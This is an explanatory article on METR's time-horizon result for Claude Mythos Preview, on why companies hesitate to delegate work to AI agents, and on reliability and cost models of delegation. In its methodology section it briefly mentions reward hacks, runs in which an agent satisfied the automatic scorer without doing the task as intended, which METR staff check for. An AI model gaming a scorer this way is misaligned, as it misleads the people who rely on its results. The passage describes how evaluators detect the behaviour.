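# Claude Mythos Preview's autonomy record and why companies hesitate to hand work to AI agents

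## METR's May 2026 result and Pethokoukis's claim

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program trained to produce text and computer code, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. On 8 May the evaluation group METR published a measurement of how well an early version of the model carries out long software tasks by itself. The result was the highest METR had recorded, and it led to a weekend of argument online about how close AI had come to doing the work of skilled employees. On 12 May the commentator James Pethokoukis argued that such a record would not by itself lead large American companies to hand real work to AI. Companies may hold back because the systems cannot yet do the work, because the companies cannot tell when a system has made a mistake, or because they have not reorganised to use it, and benchmark scores cannot establish which of these reasons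 apply.

### The measurement

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. Its staff left another AI safety organisation in 2023 to set it up. Private philanthropies supply most of its money, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star. The major AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help testing their models. Both researchers and people on Wall Street follow its best-known chart.

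METR tests AI agents, which the economist Kevin Bryan (2025) defines in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* as AI that uses tools on its own to plan and perform tasks over an extended period. When a program crashes, a chatbot can suggest why, but an agent can also open the files, change the code, run it, read the new error and try again.

To compare agents, METR pays skilled people to work through a fixed set of test tasks, its task suite, and times them. Agents then attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the same measure at a predicted success rate of 80%, and it is always shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours express how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent can run unattended,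 and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Misreading the figure as unattended running time is common, and "autonomy record", the phrase in Pethokoukis's subtitle, is loose shorthand for what METR measures.

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

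METR had access to the early Mythos Preview for a limited period in March 2026. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (about one to seven eight-hour working days), as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The interval is so wide largely because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer. METR warned when it published the result that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite, and it gives no precise estimates beyond that point.

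METR did say that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones. The result is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview was at or near the top of the measurable range, but it gives little indication of how far beyond that range the model reached. It is nearly twenty times the 50 minutes of a year earlier, though the ratio is rough because METR enlarged the suite in between.

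### Who could use the model

Hardly any company could buy Mythos Preview in May 2026, because Anthropic offered it only through a programme for securing important software. *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve organisations at the centre of the programme, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set a price of $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million returned, and committed up to $100 million in credits to cover participants' use.

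The restriction concerned computer security, not doubts about the model's usefulness. In its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic warned that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company also issued a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and test results. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first model card Anthropic had published without making the model commercially available. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. The restriction outlasted the preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to the preceding version, 5.1, as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations".

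It is hard to infer corporate distrust from Mythos Preview's record, because ordinary companies could not buy the model in May 2026. An insurer that was not using it, for example, had not turned it down, because Anthropic had not offered it. Some very large companies did have the model, and the launch partners were using it for defensive security work. Palo Alto Networks said, according to The Decoder, that three weeks of analysis with Mythos and other new models matched a year of manual penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm somewhat, but it was plainly not reluctant to use the model. Evidence of reluctance has to come from agents that ordinary companies could buy, and in May 2026 METR had either measured those at shorter time horizons than Mythos Preview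 or not yet measured them.

### Pethokoukis's essay

Pethokoukis writes on economics for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, and publishes the newsletter Faster, Please! He also wrote *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised*. He addresses his subscribers as "Up Wingers", his name for people who favour growth and technological progress. In the newsletter's *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #31*, he sorts the news into Up Wing items, such as the spread of robotaxis, and Down Wing items, such as an article predicting that AI will do less for productivity than the computer did.

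His caution about companies is thus not a general scepticism about AI, and it predates Mythos Preview. In *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?*, Pethokoukis (2024) thought it too early to know whether large language models were even a major productivity-enhancing technology, or to declare the revolution over. In *The Age of AI* (2025), he compared the slow arrival of economic evidence to the history of electrification, whose productivity gains also came late.

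*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) is Pethokoukis's essay of 12 May. In the subtitle, he claims that the record "won't by itself persuade Corporate America to hand over the wheel". Only the title, subtitle and opening paragraphs are public, and any reasons he gives for the claim are behind the paywall. In the opening, he recounts the weekend's dispute on X and reports that the model completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, though he includes METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. He then asks whether AI is "taking off" and whether the result is a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a skilled person can.

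Pethokoukis returned to the gap between AI and business repeatedly that autumn, in columns including AEI's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* (2026) and *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* (2026). In *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (2026), he cited a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, AI experts, practised forecasters and the general public. About 80% of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying* (2026), he accepted a Federal Reserve paper's conclusion that AI had so far contributed little, if anything, to the recent upturn in American productivity growth, but he expected this to change. The column closest to the May essay is *AI at the Ground-Level for Business* (2026), from 30 November. In it he predicts that plenty of established firms will eventually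 learn to integrate AI efficiently, that new firms will do so from the start, and that better technology should make the process easier, though he adds that "patience is still required."

### The argument, step by step

The subtitle is a conclusion without public premises. The following argument would support it; it is a reconstruction, and the wording is not Pethokoukis's.

1. METR's figure measures success on test tasks.
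2. A company decides whether to hand over work by looking at its own work: how reliably an agent gets it right, what an error would cost, and who would have to answer for the error.
3. An agent can improve greatly on test tasks while reliability, costs and accountability in a given company stay much as they were.
4. A new record on the test tasks therefore need not change the company's decision.

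METR itself says that its figure concerns test tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Within days of the result, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a related objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a chart based on only 50% success does not address reliable performance.

The argument depends mostly on its account of how companies decide, which is also the easiest step to doubt. Some companies can use an agent that often fails. If an automatic test can cheaply catch the bad results, the company can keep the good ones, and a higher average success rate directly affects its decision. The account fits better where errors are expensive or hard to see, or where a regulator or customer will want a named person to blame. Whether most corporate work is like this is an empirical question.

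METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon. If it is right, each new record is also indirect evidence about reliability, and a long enough series of records ought to sway even a cautious company. The words "by itself" allow for this, but they also make the conclusion modest, since few people would think one benchmark figure could persuade a board of directors.

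The essay's bolder title joins two claims that need separate evidence: that AI "can do the work" and that companies are not sure they trust it. METR's result bears only on the first, and only for tasks like those in its suite. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it observed that the agents of the day could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance, and called the link between its measurements and real-world impact unclear.

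Agents have improved a great deal since then, but unevenly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The gains continued on work that a computer can check. Results were weaker on work that called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

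The claim about trust needs different evidence, namely what managers report, permit, and pay for. It could be true even if the claim about ability is false. Companies would then be right to hesitate, and it would be misleading to describe the problem as a lack of trust, because the agents would lack the ability.

### What it means to hold back

Reporting on AI in business tends to conflate adoption, which is a company's use of AI for anything at all, with delegation, which is giving an agent a whole task and acting on the result without supervising each step. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of United States Census Bureau survey data, measures adoption by counting firms that use AI in at least one business function. A firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails could qualify. Mint's *Here’s how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* describes large companies in roughly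 that condition, with employees summarising meetings and producing first drafts of presentations while their jobs stay fundamentally the same. Pethokoukis's phrase "hand over the wheel" most naturally refers to delegation, so adoption figures alone cannot show whether he is right.

A company that is reluctant to delegate work to AI agents may not use them at all. It may use them only under close supervision, with an employee approving each step or reviewing all the output before it takes effect. Or it may let them work alone but keep them off consequential work such as payments, legal filings or changes to the systems its customers depend on. A survey that measures only whether firms use agents will miss the last two kinds of reluctance. It will count a bank as willing to delegate even if the bank uses an agent only to sort its internal mail.

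Companies may also be reluctant for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest possible reason is that agents cannot yet do enough of the work. Fortune (2026) published this argument in April, noting that agents often make silly mistakes even on tasks they are good at, and that doing part of a job is not the same as doing all of it. If ability is the main obstacle, agents should fail often when people grade them on realistic work, and companies should hand over more as the models improve.

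The same article mentions that some of the mistakes are hard to detect, which suggests that checking is a separate difficulty. A company can tolerate an agent that fails one time in five if the failures are obvious. If a wrong answer looks just like a right one, somebody has to redo much of the work to find it, and delegating no longer saves effort. Companies are therefore likely to delegate mostly work that a test can confirm with little effort, as is often possible with code. For other work, a higher success rate would change little until review also took less effort.

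A third group of commentators blames the way companies are organised. Mint's list of obstacles includes institutional inertia, messy data, and the difficulty of imagining how a company might work differently. The Washington Examiner's *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* argues that the real productivity gains will come from reorganising work, which many companies are not ready to do. It cites a study of bank employees in which a simulated reshuffling of workers across tasks raised total output by more than 7%. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, whom Pethokoukis interviewed for Faster, Please!'s *The business of AI*, compares the present stage to the electrification of factories. He likens AI assistants to light bulbs, which were easy to put in workshops, while the moving assembly line took far more work and expertise.

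Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how companies adopt AI, told Mint that the idea that firms are stuck in pilot projects is outdated, and that he constantly talks to companies "getting real value out of AI". But companies can get value from AI while supervising it closely, so his observation is stronger evidence that they are adopting AI than that they are willing to delegate to it.

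Checking problems and organisational problems can be hard to tell apart, since a company with no procedure for reviewing an agent's work has both. The obstacle is organisational if more reviewers and better procedures would remove it at a reasonable cost, and it is checking if even a well-run company would spend as much on verifying the result as on doing the work.

Comparisons between companies that can buy the same models are useful for the same reason. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* reports that agent tools such as OpenAI's Codex are used far more widely inside OpenAI than at other companies, and concludes that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organisation is set up to support it. But OpenAI is unusual because it makes the tool and does a lot of work that suits it. It would be fairer to compare new firms in ordinary industries with their established rivals.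 If the new firms delegate much more than rivals doing similar work with the same models, as Pethokoukis's November column implies they would, then a general distrust of agents is a poor explanation for why the rivals delegate less.

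## Benchmark tests: what a 16-hour horizon says about reliability

METR's 16-hour result is the length of task at which Claude Mythos Preview fails half the time. Most managers deciding whether to trust an agent would care more about the length at which it fails one time in 20, or one time in 100. METR does not publish those figures. Anyone can extrapolate them from METR's curve, but the results depend heavily on assumptions that METR has too few tasks to check.

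### From test runs to a horizon

METR first times hired professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of only the successful attempts as the length of the task, which gives one very slow worker less weight than an ordinary average would. One of the 2025 paper's main authors later estimated, in a note for METR on the method's limits, that the ordinary average would be about 25% higher. Where METR has no reliable human timings, it uses expert estimates, and when the note appeared, most of the longer tasks had no human timings at all. This matters for Mythos Preview because its result depends on the longest tasks.

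METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes its actions back and forth, and uses a small set of practice tasks to fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It runs the agent six times on each test task, about a thousand runs in all. Staff check the results for reward hacks, runs in which the agent satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task as intended, and several people review the suspicious ones. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, raising the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

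METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is one half for any b. The term (t/h)^b is the odds of failure, or the expected number of failures per success.

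Two points determine the curve, so b can be calculated from a model's 50% and 80% horizons. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The first is about 5.5 times the second. If Mythos Preview's two horizons have roughly the same ratio, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. An 80% success rate means one failure for every four successes, so (3/16)^b = 1/4, and b is about 0.83. Each doubling of a task's length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On this curve the agent would reach 95% success on tasks of about 27 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 4 minutes.

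### Estimating the 95% and 99% horizons

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in his 2025 essay *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task that takes a human t hours is then p = 2^(-t/h), where h is the 50% horizon in hours. The horizon is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. If it is 16 hours, the agent has about a 4% chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of human work.

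Ord's curve predicts higher success rates on short tasks. It also makes the 50% horizon always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. GPT-5's ratio was well above that. The ratio was higher still for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The table applies each of the three patterns to a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

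| Success rate | Logistic curve, GPT-5's ratio | Logistic curve, Opus 4.5's ratio | Ord's constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 68 minutes | 22 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 95% | 27 minutes | 6 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 22 seconds | 14 minutes |

The figures below the first row are extrapolated from a single, very imprecise estimate, not measured on Mythos Preview, and a change in that estimate would rescale every entry. At 99%, the longest figure is nearly 40 times the shortest. On all three curves, though, a horizon of two working days at 50% shrinks to minutes or less at 99%.

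Ord's idea of a constant failure rate may still be right for individual tasks. If each task had its own constant rate, and some tasks were much riskier than others of the same length, the average success rate would drop quickly at first and then level off. There would be more failures on short tasks and fewer on very long ones than with a single half-life, and METR's fitted curves show this pattern.

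METR's researchers have reservations even about the 80% figure. A METR note calls it something of an afterthought, added as a check on the main result. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, which can lower the model's calculated 80% horizon even if it has become no worse at short tasks.

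The 50% horizon may have grown much faster than the 80% horizon in 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. By the time of Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon had more than tripled, while the 80% horizon had grown by only 7 minutes. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, which is reasonable over several years, but a company could not have relied on it over those months. The comparison is shaky because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 at 50% ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

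A 99% horizon would be much harder to measure. According to the same note, it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, because an agent needs roughly that many successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. METR's suite has fewer than 300 tasks in total, with lengths from seconds to days. The extra tasks would also have to be very short, and METR finds such tasks hard to design and to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the result more. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the instructions or scoring, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

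So there is little direct evidence about the success rates that cautious companies care about most, and Marcus was right that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. According to the METR note, some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors in them are serious and hard to spot.

### Failures concentrate in particular tasks

An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have the same result on only about one task in 32.

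A company that knew which tasks belonged to the first group could hand those over and keep the rest. For recurring work, it might find out by testing the agent on last year's monthly reconciliations, for example, and comparing the results with those its accountants signed. One-off work has no such record to compare against. Six runs are also too few to show that an agent always succeeds at a task, since one that succeeds 90% of the time will still pass six runs in a row about half the time.

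Longer tasks seem to leave more room for chance. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, covers Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's tests at the time included 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. According to the essay, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (about three-quarters) at least some of the time, but only four (about a fifth) reliably. On the ten it solved only some of the time, a company would have had to check the result to know whether a particular attempt had worked. Nineteen tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the model's record looks very different depending on whether one counts occasional or reliable success.

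The essay mainly argues that agents were doing better than such counts suggest. It cites cases in which agents wrote a web browser or a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run), which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the models' horizons would have predicted. The projects had very precise specifications, and much of a browser or a compiler can be tested automatically. The cases suggest that a task's length alone is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, and that a clear specification can matter more.

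### Test tasks and jobs

METR gives several reasons not to treat its hours as hours on the job. The first is that the people it times start each task without knowing the codebase, the customers or earlier decisions. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knew the project might finish much sooner, so a 16-hour task on METR's scale may take that employee considerably less than two working days.

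The tasks are also self-contained and concentrated in software. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but were at very different levels. For tasks that an agent does by looking at a screen and operating a computer as a person would, the METR note put horizons at between 1/40 and 1/100 of those for software, partly because the models perceived images badly. Applied to 16 hours, that ratio gives roughly 10 to 24 minutes. The ratio comes from 2025 models and has probably changed since, but a company whose staff work mostly in old programs that can only be used through the screen still has reason to be wary of the 16-hour figure.

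Automatic scoring is another difference, because a task that a program can mark needs a definite right answer, which excludes work whose results people might disagree about. METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their scores fell substantially when people judged the output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Automatic scoring may also overstate agents' real performance because AI companies can train their models on anything a program can grade. To avoid this, a test designer has to build more realistic tasks than the companies use in training, which the note's author describes as hard.

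Witkin's *Against the METR graph* collects further differences that METR had listed between its tasks and real work. None of the tasks involve working with or against other agents, few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. The last difference matters most for delegation, because an agent can often retry after failing in a test but not after sending a customer the wrong contract. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers.

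That conclusion is too strong. Every model faces the same tasks, so errors in the human timings largely cancel when models are compared, and a rise from under an hour to 16 hours is too large for the choice of timed workers to explain. The objection is stronger against reading the absolute number as a measure of performance on a particular job. The METR note accepts much of this and treats the long-run growth rate as more important than any one model's exact horizon. It also says that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. The agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take a person longer to fix.

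### Reliability compared with accuracy

METR's tests measure how often an agent succeeds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University set out to measure the other qualities an operator would want to know about. They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where good average performance isn't enough. They circulated the paper in February and later published a revised version with newer models.

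They divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether repeated attempts at the same task end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or somebody words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often the agent breaks set rules while working and how much harm follows.

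Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of an agent's outcomes separately from its accuracy. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, p, and compute (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it, but also if it always fails, so a consistent agent can still be useless. A task the agent solves four times out of five scores only 0.36, even though the agent is usually right, and a task it solves half the time scores 0.

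The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent must follow an airline's policies while changing bookings or issuing refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26. It ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random in a fifth of cases and altered the format of the data. It also asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

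Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. On τ-bench reliability improved moderately, and on GAIA it barely moved. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which would make their work harder to audit. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because they have more ways of reaching a solution.

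In robustness tests, most models coped well when a tool broke or a format changed, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. Customers and employees phrase the same request in different ways, so a trial with carefully written instructions could make an agent look more reliable than it will be in production.

Recent models are better calibrated, which means their stated confidence more closely matches how often they are right. But calibration alone does not tell a company which results to review. An agent that reported 80% confidence on every task and got 80% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help anyone find the errors. The scores help with that only if they are higher on the tasks the agent gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. Models generally improved at making this distinction on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where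 some of the newest models were worse at it than their predecessors. When agents cannot identify their own likely failures, a company has to review everything or accept some undetected errors.

The headline comparison may make progress look slower than it was. The overall score leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately so that an average cannot hide a rare disaster. It therefore misses a marked fall in rule violations among the newest models, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Two of the robustness measures had little room to rise because most models were already close to the maximum. The two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, are also a small sample of office work, and the group tested each with only one scaffold. A company could build a better scaffold, with automatic checks or a second attempt when the first looks wrong.

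Even so, the low consistency is hard to dismiss, because it appeared on both benchmarks and the newest models did not reliably improve on it. It also agrees with METR's counts for Opus 4.6. Whether it should stop a company from using an agent depends on how the agent would be used. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a person who approves each suggestion catches many of the errors, which helped coding assistants spread despite their faults. They argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

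### METR's update of November 2026

By the autumn, METR's old suite was too easy for the best models. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval had already run from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR's David Rein had asked people to take the warnings about noise literally. For the update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues chose longer and more open-ended tasks that bear on whether AI can speed up AI research, so the results are more relevant to the work of AI companies than to invoices or insurance claims.

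When METR first published its exponential trend, time horizons were growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. After the January revision of the test suite, *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the growth for recent models at roughly tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. MIT Technology Review's article on the update, as summarised by Newsroom America, gives a doubling time of four months.

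If horizons at every success rate grew tenfold a year, the 99% horizon would go from 4 minutes to 16 hours in about two and a half years on the logistic curve with GPT-5's ratio. On Ord's curve, reaching 16 hours would take a little under two years. A company that hesitates only because agents fail too often would then have a short wait. But the calculation assumes that horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace, which they did not do in 2025, and that progress on test tasks carries over to the company's own work.

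The second assumption is more doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI companies can use these checks to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the correct ones. This works less well when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction.

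METR's new judgment tasks were of this kind. In one, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had included a similar task, based on a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated, among the five it used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Models had improved even at designing AI evaluations, the task on which METR's staff had found none of their work useful. METR rated the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be good enough for a busy researcher to use.

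Results from inside AI companies also fall short of the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the October success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks at 46%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons projected from benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones. People disagree about how to interpret the difference. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton paper, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update at METR, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

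## Theory: when handing over a task pays

Whether a success rate like OpenAI's 46% is good enough depends on how many failures someone catches and how much the uncaught ones cost. A small cost model shows how these trade off. Its dollar figures are illustrative, not estimates.

### A cost model

Suppose a company can have an employee do a task, at cost H, or give it to an agent and have somebody review the result. The agent costs c, the review costs r, and the agent succeeds with probability p. When the agent fails, the reviewer notices with probability d, and an employee then does the task from scratch at cost H. If the reviewer misses the failure, the company loses L. The expected cost of delegation is

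c + r + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]

and delegation pays when this is less than H.

At $100 an hour, a 16-hour task, the length of Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, costs $1,600 for an employee to do (H). In this example, the agent costs $100, a two-hour review costs $200, and the reviewer catches 90% of failures. If the agent succeeds half the time and an uncaught failure costs $10,000, delegation costs $1,520 on average, a saving of $80. If an uncaught failure costs $50,000, delegation costs $3,520 on average, more than twice the cost of the employee.

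A better agent or better review could close that gap. Delegation breaks even when the agent succeeds about 80% of the time. On METR's curve, that would take a 50% horizon of about 88 hours, assuming the same ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons as GPT-5's. With p still at 50%, delegation breaks even if the reviewer catches about 98% of failures, but only if the extra checking is nearly free. At exactly 98% the saving is $16, which ten more minutes of review would use up. A reviewer who caught every failure would be worth up to $700 a task.

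The table varies the loss and keeps the other figures the same.

| Loss from an uncaught failure | Cost of delegation at 50% success | Break-even success rate with review | Break-even success rate without review | Success rate above which review costs more than it saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,120 | 21% | 25% | 44% |
| $10,000 | $1,520 | 47% | 85% | 97.4% |
| $50,000 | $3,520 | 80% | 97% | 99.5% |
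| $200,000 | $11,020 | 94% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A benchmark record is evidence about p. The other quantities that matter most, r, d and L, depend on the company and the task, so the same record can be enough for one company to decide and irrelevant to another. Handing over a task also pays only once p passes a threshold. A company facing a $50,000 loss has no reason to change anything while p rises from 50% to 79%, so its inaction after one record is poor evidence of what it will do after the next.

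When errors are expensive, reviewing an agent's work is worthwhile until its success rate is very high. A company that still checks everything an agent produces may therefore be minimising its costs, even if its managers call this distrust.

The model assumes that employees never make mistakes, which makes delegation look worse than it is. In the $50,000 case, delegation would break even if the employee made a serious, unnoticed error about 7% of the time. The model also overstates the benefit of delegation by assuming that reviewers never reject good work. In the $10,000 case, a reviewer who wrongly rejected one good result in ten would cancel the $80 saving.

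Averages can also be misleading when failures are correlated. If an agent misreads the same clause in a thousand contracts, the losses arrive together and may ruin a company that could afford them one at a time. The model also leaves out learning by doing. Employees who hand over a kind of work stop practising it and may become worse at reviewing it, which lowers d. At the same time, the company learns which tasks the agent does well and can delegate more of them, which raises p.

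### When checking is the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of automation around the cost of checking. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost to verify the work stays high because it takes human time. Work is safe to automate when both costs are low. Work that an agent can do cheaply but that is too expensive to check falls into what they call the runaway risk zone. They argue that AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can check those in seconds.

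If checking a result takes much more effort than producing one, the rate of checking limits how much work gets finished. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, derives this for new knowledge, but it applies to office work as well. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and spends two hours on each result can check only 20 a week, however fast the agent is. The paper also allows for the possibility that checking effort rises faster than the length of the result. Longer time horizons would then make the shortage of reviewers worse.

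Catalini and colleagues, however, expect competition to push companies into deploying agents whose work they cannot check, because the company keeps the savings while other people bear part of the losses. In the cost model, too, a company that bears only a fifth of a $50,000 loss treats L as $10,000 and delegates. If the theory is right, costly checking alone does not explain hesitation, and the hesitant companies should mostly be those that expect to pay for their own errors.

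A company could cut the cost of review by having a second AI do it. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots, so the second would miss exactly the errors the first tends to make. If the AI reviewer caught only half of the failures, delegation in the $10,000 case would cost $3,000, even if the review were free.

Catalini and colleagues forecast a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can check, assuming that human time remains the limit on checking. That assumption is plausible for a legal opinion but much less so for code, where automatic tests already do part of the checking and work quite differently from the agent that wrote it. They themselves recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly. Such tools would lower r or raise d even if the agent's ability stayed the same.

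### Chains and weak links

Most jobs consist of several steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 in his O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. His model multiplies the qualities of the steps together, so if each of ten steps goes right 95% of the time, all ten go right only about 60% of the time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the everyday example of a cook who follows only most of the steps of a recipe.

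Recent work applies the idea to AI. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), workers freed from one task spend the time on their remaining tasks and do them better, so the value of automating a task depends on which others the company has automated. A company may then need to automate several tasks together or none of them, and its use of AI can jump even though the technology improves smoothly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti apply the weak-link idea to the whole economy. Even with unlimited output of some tasks, total output stays finite because the tasks people still do limit it. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 in their preliminary simulation.

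A multiplying chain of errors seems to argue against delegating long jobs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why it may not. In their model a person can do a step by hand or check an AI's attempt at it. The company can also let the AI run several consecutive steps as a chain and have a person check only the final output. If the check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time is

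t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

because the worker sends the AI back to the start until the result is right. A longer chain succeeds less often, but needs no extra checkpoint.

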